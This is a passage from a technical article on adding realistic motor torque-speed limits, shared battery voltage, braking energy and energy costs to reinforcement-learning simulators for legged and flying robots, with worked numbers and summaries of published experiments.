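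That rule closed only one loophole. Sims warned that the creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors, and he kept a reel of outtakes in which they cheated in unexpected ways. His strength cap was also a single number for each joint, which did not fall at high speed or with fatigue.

Animators often drive simulated human figures by applying torques directly to the joints, and the resulting motion can require torques that no person could produce. In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) replaced constant torque bounds with more realistic limits that depend on the joints' angles and speeds. They learned these limits, along with a formula for metabolic energy, from a detailed muscle simulator. With both in place, figures without simulated muscles moved much like figures that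 had them. For a robot, a motor's torque-speed envelope similarly limits the torque available at each speed.

An engineer can catch gross cases with simple arithmetic. Suppose a 30 kg robot jumps by straightening two example knees through 1.5 rad each. The knees can do at most 2 × 54 × 1.5 = 162 joules of work, which lifts the robot's centre of mass by 0.55 metres from the bottom of the crouch. If the simulated robot rises by a metre, knees working within their torque limit can't have supplied all the energy. The hips, the ankles or a spring may legitimately have supplied the rest, so the engineer should add up those contributions before blaming the motor model.

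### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks use the unchanged policy and a log of commands, applied torques and joint speeds. The log should record torque and speed at every physics step, because brief violations can fall between the policy's commands. Random exploration should be off, since it adds its own jitter.

1. **Plot torque against speed for each joint and draw the real envelope on top.** When the example knee drives its load at a speed of ω rad/s, its torque must stay below both 54 N·m and 4.5 × (48 − 1.8ω) N·m. Points outside show that the simulator is supplying torque the motor does not have. Braking needs its own boundary, because back-EMF then helps to drive the current. A joint may also legitimately exceed the motor's top speed if gravity or an impact spins it, provided the motor isn't still pushing it forward.

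2. **Measure the share of time each joint spends at its limit.** Counting the steps within about 2% of the limit is enough. A high share suggests that effort is free, but the fastest motion of a real machine also runs along its envelope, and a small motor carrying a heavy load saturates often. What matters is whether the limit in question belongs to the real motor or only to the simulator.

3. **Compute the frequency spectrum of the commands.** Mysore and colleagues summarise it in one number, Sm = (2/(n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i, where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling rate. The score is useful for comparing policies on the same task and means little across tasks. Footfalls and recoveries from a push also produce high frequencies. Repeating the run without sensor noise shows how much of the jitter comes from noise.

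4. **Find the peak power, for each joint and for the whole robot.** The example knee can deliver at most 1,080 watts, at 54 N·m and 20 rad/s, although its box limit allows 1,440. For the whole robot, the engineer adds the winding heat and compares the total with what the battery can supply. A landing can make a joint's speed jump for a single timestep, so an isolated spike matters less than a plateau.

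5. **Rerun the policy with the limits switched on.** The starting positions and random seeds should stay the same, and switching on one limit at a time shows which of them matters. If the score holds, the policy did not need the missing torque. If it collapses, this policy depended on it, but the task may still be possible, and only retraining with the limits in place can settle that. To cover heat and charge as well, some runs should begin with a hot motor or a nearly empty battery.

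The leg swing used earlier to test the timestep, run under the box limit, shows why one check isn't enough. The spectrum looks ideal because the command never changes. The knee is always at the torque limit, which is also the real limit for most of the swing. But the plot of torque against speed shows the last 23% of the swing outside the envelope, and the peak power is well above the motor's 1,080 watts. With the voltage limit switched on, the leg reaches 24 rad/s over the same travel instead of 26.

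## Adding the motor's torque-speed limit

Two equations and a current limit describe most of a motor's torque-speed envelope, which is the set of torque and speed pairs the motor can reach. The voltage balance is

v = iR + Kω

where v is the voltage the drive applies, i the current, R the winding resistance, K the motor constant and ω the speed of the motor shaft. Pushing the current through the winding takes iR volts, and overcoming the back-EMF takes Kω volts. The torque law is

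τ = Ki

As Google DeepMind explains, both equations share the same constant because energy is conserved. The electrical power spent against the back-EMF, iKω, has to equal the mechanical power at the shaft, τω. Eliminating the current gives

τ = (K/R)(v − Kω)

At a fixed voltage, torque falls in a straight line as speed rises. The drive can apply any voltage between −V and V, where V is the bus voltage, and it keeps the current between −i_max and i_max, mainly to protect the winding from heat. At shaft speed ω, the torque must therefore lie between

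τ_upper = min(K i_max, (K/R)(V − Kω))

τ_lower = max(−K i_max, −(K/R)(V + Kω))

These formulas assume that the current settles instantly. This causes little error, because a winding with the example knee's 0.4 ohm resistance and an inductance of 0.3 millihenries has a time constant of 0.75 milliseconds, much shorter than a 5-millisecond physics step. Bjelonic and colleagues reach a similar view about their legged robots. They say that the drive delivers the requested torque almost exactly at low and moderate speeds, with policy commands that vary no faster than 25 times a second. At high speed, they say, the available voltage and current limit the torque, and the current controller's response matters less.

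### The example knee

With the knee's 9:1 gear included and ω now standing for the speed of the joint, the upper bound becomes the formula from the diagnostic checks:

τ ≤ min(54, 4.5 × (48 − 1.8ω)) N·m

Pushing the current limit of 30 amperes through the winding takes 12 volts, which leaves 36 volts for the back-EMF. The back-EMF reaches 36 volts at 20 rad/s, so the knee has its full torque up to that speed. At 24 rad/s the back-EMF is 43.2 volts, and the remaining 4.8 volts push 12 amperes, enough for 21.6 N·m. At 26.7 rad/s the back-EMF equals the supply voltage and no torque remains.

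The real motor's power peaks at 1,080 watts, at this corner of the envelope. The box limit allows up to 1,440 watts, at 26.7 rad/s, where the real motor has no torque. That higher figure equals 48 volts times 30 amperes, the electrical power the motor draws at full voltage and current. A box built this way in effect treats the winding as having no resistance, so that all the electrical power becomes mechanical power.

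A box-shaped limit with its corner at 20 rad/s, the kind of choice Chen and colleagues made for the Booster T1, would exclude all of the knee's driving torque above that speed. This hardly matters for a slow walk but could matter a great deal for a sprint.

### Why braking has a different limit

A motor drives a joint when its torque points in the direction of motion, and brakes it when the torque points the other way. Driving the knee with 30 amperes at 24 rad/s takes 43.2 volts to overcome the back-EMF plus 12 volts for the winding, and the total of 55.2 volts is more than the supply can provide. Braking with 30 amperes at the same speed takes only 43.2 − 12 = 31.2 volts, because the back-EMF already pushes current in the braking direction. The knee can therefore brake with its full 54 N·m.

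Braking at 24 rad/s absorbs 1,296 watts of mechanical power from the moving leg, of which 360 watts heat the winding and 936 watts flow back towards the battery.

| Joint speed (rad/s) | Box limit (N·m) | Driving limit (N·m) | Braking limit (N·m) | Most driving power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 540 |
| 20 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 1,080 |
| 24 | 54 | 21.6 | 54 | 518 |
| 26.7 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 0 |

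If an impact spins the knee to 30 rad/s, the back-EMF exceeds the supply voltage and the upper bound becomes −27 N·m. The motor then brakes the joint with at least 27 N·m whatever the controller commands, provided the supply can absorb the current.

Simulators differ in whether they set separate torque limits for driving and braking. Newton's DC-motor clamp computes upper and lower limits from the signed speed, and *OmniXtreme* (2026), a method for training acrobatic humanoids, also makes the limit depend on whether torque and speed are aligned. NVIDIA's PhysX envelope uses absolute values, so the simulated knee would get only 21.6 N·m for braking at 24 rad/s. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Olsen and Alexis, 2026) uses a similar symmetric rule for a jumping robot designed for Mars. The rule allows full torque up to a cutoff speed, then reduces it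 linearly to zero at the no-load speed, with values from the motor maker's specifications.

A symmetric envelope is conservative because it excludes torque that the motor can produce. But it weakens the legs during landings, when they have to slow fast-moving joints, and a policy may learn an unnecessarily stiff or overly cautious landing to compensate. Above the no-load speed, Olsen and Alexis's rule sets the motor torque to zero, so a joint that an impact pushes past that speed coasts, whereas a real motor would slow it down.

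### Clipping during training

To enforce the envelope, the simulator does the following at every physics step:

1. It converts the joint's speed to the motor's speed.
2. It computes the upper and lower torque bounds at that speed and the present bus voltage.
3. It cuts the torque requested by the PD controller back to the nearest bound.
4. It converts the result to joint torque and applies it.

Clipping the torque once per policy command is not enough, because the joint's speed, and therefore its torque limit, can change considerably before the next command. At full torque, the lower leg from the earlier examples accelerates at 200 rad/s², so it can gain up to 4 rad/s between commands from a policy running at 50 Hz. If the leg starts at 20 rad/s, a gain of 4 rad/s cuts the available torque by more than half.

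The settings are easy to get wrong. Isaac Lab's `DCMotor` needs a `saturation_effort`, an `effort_limit` and a `velocity_limit`. According to Google DeepMind, which lists the equivalents of its own settings, `saturation_effort` is the stall torque, the torque at standstill under full voltage with no current limit. For the knee that is 4.5 × 48 = 216 N·m, although the drive limits the joint to 54 N·m. The correct values are therefore 216 N·m for `saturation_effort`, 54 N·m for `effort_limit` and 26.7 rad/s for `velocity_limit`. Entering 54 for both torques makes the available torque fall as soon as the joint starts moving. At 20 rad/s, the simulated knee then has only 13.5 N·m, a quarter of what the motor can produce at that speed.

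Later work on legged robots takes this procedure from *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023). A journal version, *Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion With Motor Operating Region Constraints*, followed in 2025. An earlier planner for the MIT humanoid used measured torque-speed curves, but only for driving. Shin and colleagues used the whole envelope, including braking, to train KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot.

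They trained one policy with clipping and one without, and both ran at 6.5 m/s in simulation. They then tested both policies on the real robot on a treadmill, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counting a step as passed if the robot kept up for ten seconds. The policy trained with clipping reached 6.5 m/s, while the other reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. This is more direct evidence of the optimistic bias than Tao and colleagues' comparison, which was done in simulation.

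The torque-speed envelope also mattered more than the team's other changes. Without a reward for a symmetrical gait, the robot still reached 6.0 m/s, and with its original, heavier feet it reached 5.5 m/s.

Below 3 m/s, the policy trained without the torque-speed limit still stayed within it, and lost no reward when Shin and colleagues turned the limit on in simulation. The policy began to lose reward at about 4 m/s, and the loss grew with speed. An engineer who tested the two policies only at walking pace would have concluded that the limit made no difference.

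Clipping also reduced the share of the policy's commands that fell outside the envelope; in runs with four random seeds, that share settled at a lower level when the simulator clipped them. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the reward for smooth actions. A sudden change to a command beyond the motor's limit lowers that reward without producing any more torque. If that is right, training without a smoothness term does little to discourage commands for impossible torques, even though the simulator never applies them.

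Early in each stance phase, the torque and speed of Hound's knee motor also followed the braking boundary of the envelope. The team charged the battery to 81 volts, 3 volts below its maximum, to leave room for the current that flows back during braking.

### A flip with and without the envelope

In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the envelope on a harder motion, a front flip. Their robot is a single leg with a knee, a two-axis ankle and a flat foot. It weighs 12.45 kg and stands 89 cm tall.

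The motion lasts two seconds. The robot pushes off by straightening its knee and driving with its ankle, then folds the knee in mid-air. Folding reduces the robot's moment of inertia, which in simulation raised its rate of rotation from 7.4 to 10.6 rad/s. The push-off and the fold both need torque at high joint speed, where a box limit and a real envelope differ most.

The team trained one policy with the fixed torque and speed limits from the robot's URDF file, and another with the motor's torque-speed envelope. The first policy completed the flip in simulation under the fixed limits. When the researchers ran the same policy with the envelope on, the robot left the ground with too little rotation and landed before completing the flip. The policy's commands exceeded the envelope at push-off and while the knee was folding.

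The policy trained with the envelope completed the flip in simulation and on the real robot. On hardware, its commands stayed inside the envelope and the measured torques followed them. (Its training also included a penalty on gear loads, which the team added after an ankle gear broke.)

So the flip was within the motors' reach all along, and only the box-trained policy's way of doing it was impossible.

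Kang and colleagues do not report trying the flip on the real robot with the box-trained policy, so its failure has been shown only in simulation. I expect it would fail there too, given how closely the real torques tracked the modelled limits. The experiment also compared only one policy of each kind, on one robot and one motion.

### Refinements to the envelope

The straight-line envelope leaves out several effects, and the robot's task determines which of them are worth adding.

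**Gear losses** matter at every speed, and most in jumps and lifts. With a gearbox efficiency of 85%, the knee's 54 N·m becomes 45.9 N·m when the motor drives the joint. When the motor brakes the joint, gear friction adds to the motor's resistance, so the same motor torque can resist about 63.5 N·m. NVIDIA multiplies the maximum torque by the efficiency and leaves the top speed unchanged, which is right for driving. Google DeepMind's workaround of lowering the motor constant would raise the knee's simulated top speed from 26.7 to 31.4 rad/s.

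The linkage between motor and joint can also change the limit. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026) describes humanoids whose ankles move through closed linkages, with two motors together driving two axes. A constant limit at the motors then becomes a limit at the joint that varies with posture, so fixed limits on each joint axis may be too strict in one posture and too loose in another. On Hound, turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox, so the knee motor's speed depends on both joints. In both cases the simulator should clip torque at the motor. If it can't, Isaac Lab's `RemotizedPDActuator` at least accepts torque limits that depend on the joint angle.

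**Magnetic saturation** matters at high current, for example when a robot jumps or carries a heavy load. The iron in a motor can carry only so much magnetic flux, and as it fills up, each extra ampere adds less torque. Shin and colleagues take as the motor's peak torque the point where the real value has fallen 20% below the straight line. Tao and colleagues model the loss as

τ_output = τ_c (1 − α |τ_c| / τ_m)

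where τ_c is the commanded torque, τ_m the maximum torque and α a constant fitted to measurements. If α were 0.2 for the example knee, a command of 54 N·m would produce 43.2, but a command of 10 would still produce 9.6.

Hound's controller corrects for this on the robot. The team measured torque against current on one motor, fitted a quadratic curve and used it to send the extra current each torque needs. This works until the drive reaches its current limit. A simulator of such a robot should lower the maximum torque to what the motor produces at full current, but it shouldn't subtract the loss below that maximum, because the controller already compensates for it.

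**The d-axis voltage** matters when speed and current are both high. Most legged robots use brushless motors, and engineers describe the currents in these with two axes that rotate with the rotor. The d-axis points along the field of the magnets, and current on the q-axis makes the torque. Many drives hold the d-axis current at zero, and simple models then assume that the d-axis voltage is zero as well. It isn't, because the winding's inductance couples the axes:

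v_q = Ri + Kω,  v_d = −pLωi,  v_q² + v_d² ≤ V²

Here p is the number of pole pairs, L is the inductance and ω is again the speed of the motor shaft. The d-axis voltage produces no torque but uses part of the supply voltage.

V in this formula is the maximum voltage the drive can apply to the motor in these coordinates. Tao and colleagues set it to 0.95 times the bus voltage divided by √3. The √3 comes from the three-phase winding, and the 0.95 is a safety margin. K and R must follow the same convention, or the envelope will be off by a constant factor.

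Suppose the knee's motor has 14 pole pairs and an inductance of 0.3 millihenries, with its other constants unchanged. The corner then moves from 20 to 17.6 rad/s. The available torque drops from 54 to 40 N·m at 20 rad/s, and from 21.6 to 17.8 N·m at 24 rad/s. The no-load speed stays the same because there is no d-axis voltage without current. NVIDIA's straight-line model can't reproduce this curve. For motors with significant inductance, NVIDIA recommends taking the slope from the no-load and rated points on the data sheet, which accounts for some of the lost torque.

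The same term can weaken braking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*VRA*, 2026) point out that a fast-turning motor may brake weakly at first and more strongly as it slows down. The example knee with an inductance of 0.3 millihenries narrowly avoids this because it keeps its full braking torque up to 27.1 rad/s.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a linear envelope on two real motors. They measured it at 48 volts, scaled it to supplies of 24 and 36 volts, and gave the motors sudden torque commands of 20 or 30 N·m. Their limit, which includes the d-axis term, predicted whether the drive would run out of voltage more accurately than the linear envelope did. Some of the improvement may have come from other parts of their method, which also predicts a few steps ahead and uses the measured voltage to correct itself.

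These formulas all assume zero d-axis current. Some drives use d-axis current to counteract the magnets (field weakening), and their motors can run faster than the envelope allows. The drive's firmware is worth checking for this before blaming a policy for exceeding the limit. The constants may also need checking. For a stunt-performing bicycle robot, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the torque limits from current, bus voltage and a torque constant that the team measured on its own test rig.

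### Faster running with a tighter limit

Tao and colleagues' sprinting robot, BlackPanther2, spends much of its time at high speed and high current, where saturation and the d-axis voltage both matter. In their comparison of motor models, the refined model includes both effects, while the simple DC model omits the d-axis voltage. They used the same reward terms, range of speed commands and amount of training for every motor model.

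The researchers also varied how the simulator chose speed commands during training. Their scheduling method keeps each new command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, while the alternative draws commands at random from the whole range. They trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo. In the tests, the robot had to speed up at no more than 4 m/s², hold its speed and slow down again. The last column of the table shows how much the body pitched and rolled relative to the full method, which is set to 1.

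| Motor model | Speed commands | Top speed in MuJoCo (m/s) | Pitching and rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | Scheduled | 12.4 | 1.00 |
| Simple DC | Scheduled | 11.7 | 1.07 |
| Box limit | Scheduled | 11.0 | 1.21 |
| Refined | Random | 11.0 | 1.45 |
| Box limit | Random | 9.4 | 0.88 |

The refined model allows the least torque but produced the fastest robot. The test applies its own limits whichever model the policy trained with, and a policy trained under similar limits can choose a stride that works within them. Removing command scheduling reduced speed by 1.4 m/s, the same amount as replacing the refined model with a box-shaped limit.

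With the full method, the real robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, with tethers to limit sideways drift and catch falls but not to pull it along. Outdoors on concrete, it covered 100 metres in 11.67 seconds and peaked at 11.65 m/s.

Testing policies in a second simulator can show that they don't depend on quirks of the first, but not that the second has the right motor limits. Tao and colleagues describe those limits only as "realistic dynamic constraints", so we can't rule out that the test gave the refined model an advantage.

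The treadmill result is another reason for caution, because it was 0.8 m/s faster than the simulated top speed, and the refined and simple models differ by only 0.7 m/s. Running on a belt differs from running on simulated ground, but the MuJoCo test evidently doesn't predict top speed precisely enough to settle a difference of that size. Running the box-trained and DC-trained policies on BlackPanther2 itself would settle it. I find the case for replacing a box with some kind of envelope strong, mostly because of Hound. The case for the d-axis term is plausible on physical grounds, but running speeds have not yet demonstrated it.

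Tao and colleagues also noticed that loosening the hip limits in simulation made conditions easier for the knees. A missing limit at one joint can therefore affect other joints. If only the hip motors are unrealistic, a plot of the knees' torque against speed may still look normal.

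## Adding power limits, battery charge and energy cost

Every torque-speed envelope assumes a supply voltage, and so far the example knee has had its own 48-volt supply. In a robot, all the joints share one battery. The battery's internal resistance makes its voltage drop when current flows, so a hard push by one leg leaves less voltage for the motors in the other. Clipping each joint to its own fixed envelope cannot reproduce this, because each joint's limit depends on what all the joints are doing at that moment.

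### The shared power budget

At any instant the battery must supply

V_bus I = P_idle + Σ (R i² + τω)

where I is the battery current and the sum runs over the motors. For each motor, R i² is the heat in the winding and τω is the mechanical power at the shaft. P_idle is the draw of the computers, sensors and drive electronics, which continues when the robot does nothing. The battery adds a second equation,

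V_bus = V_oc − R_b I

in which V_oc is its voltage without a load and R_b its internal resistance.

A 48-volt battery with a resistance of 0.1 ohm loses 6 volts at 60 amperes, so the bus falls to 42 volts. Two example knees together draw 60 amperes when both run at full current and full voltage. Pushing 30 amperes through a winding still takes 12 volts, which leaves 30 volts for the back-EMF instead of 36. The highest speed at which the knee can produce full torque therefore drops from 20 to 16.7 rad/s.

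Above that speed, the joints compete for power. The results below come from solving the two equations for identical knees that all drive at 20 rad/s, ignoring the idle draw.

| Knees driving at 20 rad/s | Bus voltage (V) | Current in each motor (A) | Torque at each knee (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, ideal 48 V supply | 48 | 30 | 54 |
| One | 45.6 | 24 | 43.2 |
| Two | 44 | 20 | 36 |
| Four | 42 | 15 | 27 |

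Batteries and their protection circuits also cap the current. Bjelonic and colleagues' policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 53 kg, ran at about 4 m/s in simulation, but the real robot peaked near 3 m/s because its battery delivers no more than 32 amperes. They had fitted the joint models carefully, but they list bus-voltage and current limits among the things still to add.

The idle draw takes a large share of the budget. In *Stay Seated* (2026), a humanoid drew 111 watts while standing still and 101 watts while sitting on a chair, in one 60-second trial each. At that rate, sitting would empty its 421 watt-hour battery in a little over four hours.

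### A sagging battery in the simulator

Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, put a shared battery into training. Their robot jumps up to a set of monkey bars, swings along them on hooks and jumps down again. At every step, the simulated voltage moves towards

V_target = 51 − 0.0375 S

where S is the sum of all the joint torques in N·m, regardless of sign. V_target cannot go below 30 volts or above 51, and the voltage follows it with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The ratio of the present voltage to 51 volts then scales the stall torque and the no-load speed of every motor, which lowers the sloping part of each envelope.

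The lag also prevents the simulated current from oscillating. If a simulator computed each step's torque from the previous step's voltage with no lag, the current in each motor would alternate between 30 and 0 amperes forever with the four example knees at 20 rad/s. With a 0.1-second lag and a 5-millisecond step, the current settles at the 15 amperes in the table.

When trained without the battery model, the robot drew so much current during the jump that it browned out, meaning that the voltage fell too low to keep it running. Ongan and colleagues then trained with the model and a reward penalty on voltages below 40 volts. No hardware trial browned out after that, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. Because they added the model and the penalty together, the result does not separate their effects. In the run they plot, the joints' mechanical power peaked at 2.11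 kilowatts and the voltage still dipped to 34.7 volts, well below the 40-volt threshold.

Their formula is weak because the voltage sag depends on torque rather than power. A robot hanging motionless from a bar lowers the simulated voltage as much as one that jumps with the same total torque, although the jump draws far more power from the battery. The team tuned the formula to logs of real jumps, so it is most trustworthy for jumping. For other motions, computing the current from the power balance is safer and takes little computation.

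### Where braking energy goes

When a joint brakes, its mechanical power τω is negative, but the winding still heats up. At full torque, the example knee's winding produces 360 watts of heat, so braking returns power to the battery only above 6.7 rad/s and drains it below that speed.

At 24 rad/s, two braking knees together return 1,872 watts. Joints that are driving at that moment can use some of this power, and the rest flows into the battery. If all of the power goes to the battery, the bus voltage rises to 51.6 volts. A full battery may not be able to take the current, and the voltage then climbs until a resistor turns the surplus into heat or the motor drives shut down.

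Robots differ in how much braking energy they recover. Bjelonic and colleagues multiply negative mechanical power by a regeneration coefficient, which is 0.3 for two of their robots and zero for ANYmal. They apply the coefficient after summing power over all the joints, so braking power at one joint fully offsets driving power at another before any loss is counted. A simulator that returns all braking energy to the battery underestimates how much energy a bouncy gait uses.

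### Battery charge as a state

Sag recovers within seconds, but lost charge does not come back during a run. To track it, a simulator needs one more variable, the state of charge s, which follows

ds/dt = −I/Q

where Q is the battery's capacity. A curve from the battery's data sheet then gives V_oc for each value of s.

Suppose the example battery's V_oc falls from 48 volts when full to 42 when nearly empty, and a running gait needs both knees to deliver 54 N·m each at 16 rad/s. The full battery can just supply this, but near the end of the charge each knee gets only 39.6 N·m. A policy trained only at full charge has learned a stride that depends on the higher torque and has had no training with less.

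A short episode barely drains a battery, so some episodes have to start with a partly drained one. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) start each training episode with their drone's single-cell battery at a random voltage between 3.45 and 4.20 volts. Their battery model adds up past load to represent depletion and uses four filters, with time constants from 0.02 to 6 seconds, to represent voltage sag and recovery. It estimates load from the motor commands and rotor speeds, so it needs no current sensor. On flights not used to fit the model, its typical voltage error was 32 millivolts.

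Many drones already correct for falling battery voltage. The firmware applies a larger fraction of the voltage to the motors, which keeps the thrust roughly constant until the fraction reaches 100%. The drone therefore responds to the policy's commands much as usual for most of the flight, but loses thrust in the hardest turns.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested whether a policy flies better when it is given the battery voltage. They compared three policies on a 38-gram drone, all trained with the battery model. The first kept the firmware's conservative thrust limit, the second had a higher limit, and the third had the higher limit plus a voltage reading averaged over about ten seconds. On a circle at 3.84 m/s, their tracking errors were 14.3, 8.5 and 7.2 cm, respectively. Over a 20-lap race, their times were 106.2, 99.8 and 95.2 seconds.

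Most of the gain thus came from the higher limit, and the voltage reading added less. The team flew one trained policy per method, chosen from three by its simulated results, in three long races, so part of the 4.5% gap between the last two methods may be luck in training. A simulation test still supports a real effect, because the policy flew circles considerably worse when given a recording from a nearly empty battery while its own was full. In racing, the wrong reading lengthened lap times by 1.8% on a weak battery and had almost no effect on a full one.

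A policy can also infer the battery's condition without reading the voltage. Swift, the drone that beat human champions in 2023, trained with a battery model but received no voltage input, according to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) has a memory of past images, rotation rates and motor speeds. It uses these to estimate the highest motor speed it can still reach, and it changes its path as the battery drains.

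On the monkey-bar humanoid, the deployed policy doesn't receive the voltage either, although the teacher policies it learned from did. The battery model also has no charge variable and keeps the resting voltage at 51 V, so training covers the voltage dip during a jump but not the lower voltage of a battery drained by repeated jumps.

### OmniXtreme: separate limits for separate failures

The best evidence on which limits matter for which motions comes from *OmniXtreme*, in which one policy performs flips, breakdancing and martial arts on a Unitree G1 humanoid. *OmniXtreme* first trained a large policy to imitate many specialist policies, using conventional motor limits. It then froze that policy and trained a small second policy, using more realistic hardware limits, to add corrections to the first policy's commands.

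The knee motor's maximum torque is 111 N·m for driving and 131 N·m for braking. Both limits stay constant up to 14.5 rad/s, then fall linearly to zero at 22.7 rad/s. After clipping the torque to these limits, the simulator subtracts friction, about 6 N·m at 14.5 rad/s. Letting the braking limit fall to zero is stricter than the physics requires.

These envelopes limit each motor separately, so they don't cap the robot's total power. The G1 in these experiments has six motors of this type, two at each hip and one at each knee, and each can deliver 1,610 watts at the corner of its envelope. Together they could deliver 9.7 kilowatts, more than four times the peak power of the monkey-bar humanoid.

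For braking, the researchers added a penalty on each knee's negative power:

penalty = 10 × (max(0, −τω − 150) / 500)²

The penalty applies to each knee separately and does not model the battery. Braking below 150 watts carries no penalty, but the penalty is 0.9 per step at 300 watts and 10 at 650 watts. The rewards for following the motion total at most 5 per step, so the penalty quickly outweighs them as braking power rises.

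The team then ran the robot with these measures added one after another.

| Skill | First policy alone | With motor limits | And wider randomisation | And braking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Tripped power protection | Stable |

Flips needed only the motor limits. Breakdancing, which involves many quick contacts, also needed training under more varied conditions (wider randomisation). Acrobatics still failed, but for a different reason. Hard landings made the knees absorb so much power that they triggered the robot's protection. Perhaps the wider randomisation let the policy survive long enough to reach that limit. The comparison reports only whether each type of motion succeeded, not how often, and doesn't include a test of the braking penalty without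 the wider randomisation, so it doesn't show whether acrobatics needed both.

In 157 trials of 24 motions, the complete method succeeded 91% of the time. Flips succeeded in 96% of 55 attempts, and acrobatics in 80% of 15. Most of the remaining failures again happened during hard landings, where the motors drew too much current, the robot hit a power limit or the battery voltage fell too low. The same motions ran reliably in simulation.

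Battery voltage can be low at landing, even though braking at higher speeds returns energy, because the leg soon slows to speeds at which braking draws power and then pushes up again. A simulated battery with a sagging voltage could model this phase, which a penalty on negative power cannot account for.

### Energy as a cost

To make a policy economical, the reward has to put a price on energy, because a training episode ends long before the battery runs flat. The usual yardstick is the cost of transport,

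CoT = E / (m g d)

which is the energy E used to move a robot of mass m over a distance d, divided by its weight times that distance. It has no unit, so it allows comparisons between machines and animals of different sizes.

When effort is free, every gait that holds the commanded speed earns the same reward, and nothing favours a walk over a string of hops. Engineers used to fix this by prescribing the gait or by adding many small penalties. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced most of these with a single energy term. Apart from a bonus for staying up and penalties for drifting sideways or turning, their reward was

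−20 |v − v_target| − 0.04 Σ τω

They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds on a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s, moving diagonal legs together, and bounded at 1.5 m/s, with all feet off the ground for about half of each stride. The real robot placed its feet in the same order. The walk used 31 units of energy per metre, compared with 87 for a conventional controller with a prescribed gait. At the highest speed, the learned policy used 91 units per metre, nearly as much as the conventional controller's 94.

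Minimizing energy did not produce natural gaits at every speed when Fu and colleagues trained one policy on all speeds at once. The policy learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where trotting wastes energy. They had to train separate policies for different speeds first and then combine them.

Their energy term also counts only mechanical work and, as written, treats all braking energy as recovered. Over a full stride on level ground, the net work equals the energy lost to impacts, slipping and friction. The term therefore discourages stamping and sliding, but it ignores heat in the motor windings. *Towards bridging the gap* adds this heat and scales negative work by the regeneration coefficient. Its reward needs only three more terms, for velocity, collisions and foot speed at touchdown.

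ANYmal learned with that reward to walk with straighter knees, which need less torque to support its weight. Its cost of transport was 1.27, down from 1.86 in the group's earlier work. The earlier figure was measured on an older version of the robot on a warmer day, so the new policy may not account for the whole improvement. Electronics account for 0.50 of the 1.27 and the idling motor drives for 0.24, and a policy can reduce these shares only by covering the distance in less time. The total cost of transport for dogs is about 0.48.

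### When an energy term misleads

A robot often uses the least energy by standing still. In the reward that Fu and colleagues used, a robot that stands still loses 20 times the target speed for not walking and receives the same amount as a bonus for staying up, so its total is zero. Walking at the target speed earns more only if it uses less than 20/0.04 = 500 joules per metre, where 0.04 is the weight on energy. The finished gaits use far less, assuming that the reported energies are in joules. If the energy weight were ten times larger, the threshold would be 50 joules per metre, and the 1.5 m/s policy would earn more reward by standing still than by bounding.

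The danger is greater early in training, because a clumsy gait uses much more energy than a finished one. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore start with no energy penalty and phase it in, typically reaching half strength after 500 training iterations. *ECO* (2026) treats energy use as a constraint when training a 4.8 kg humanoid and has the training algorithm adjust the penalty weight, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it.

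*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) points out that mechanical power underestimates battery current when a robot exerts high torque with little motion. The example knee holding a crouch at 27 N·m does no mechanical work, but its winding turns 90 watts into heat. An energy penalty based on mechanical power alone therefore wouldn't reward a policy for straightening that leg.

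Leaving out the idle draw biases the choice of speed. On the running track, ANYmal's electronics and drives used about 320 of its 556 watts, or roughly 390 joules per metre. At half the speed, they would use twice as much energy per metre, so a planner that counts only the energy of motion may choose a speed that drains the battery over a shorter distance.

An energy term also penalizes total energy use, which does not directly limit peak current or the load on any single motor. A gait with a low cost of transport can still draw 60 amperes for a tenth of a second and brown out the robot, or load one motor until it overheats.

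## Adding backlash, friction and flexibility in the gears

The motor's torque reaches the leg through a gearbox, which most simulators treat as a perfect gear ratio with no play, friction or bending. Almost all of these missing effects change how the joint moves rather than cap what it can do, so, as with signal delay, leaving them out doesn't necessarily make the simulated robot perform better than the real one. Gear friction, for example, makes a joint harder to move but easier to hold still.

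The simplest of these effects is the rotor's inertia, which simulators already support under the name "armature". Behind a gear of ratio N, the rotor spins N times as fast as the joint. Its kinetic energy is therefore ½J(Nω)², where J is its own inertia and ω the joint speed, the same as that of an inertia N²J turning with the joint. If the example knee's rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², its 9:1 gear multiplies this by 81, to 0.0081 kg·m², or only 3% of the lower leg's 0.27 kg·m². A cheap servo with a ratio of 350 multiplies its rotor's inertia by more than 120,000, and the result can exceed the inertia of the limb it moves.

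### Backlash

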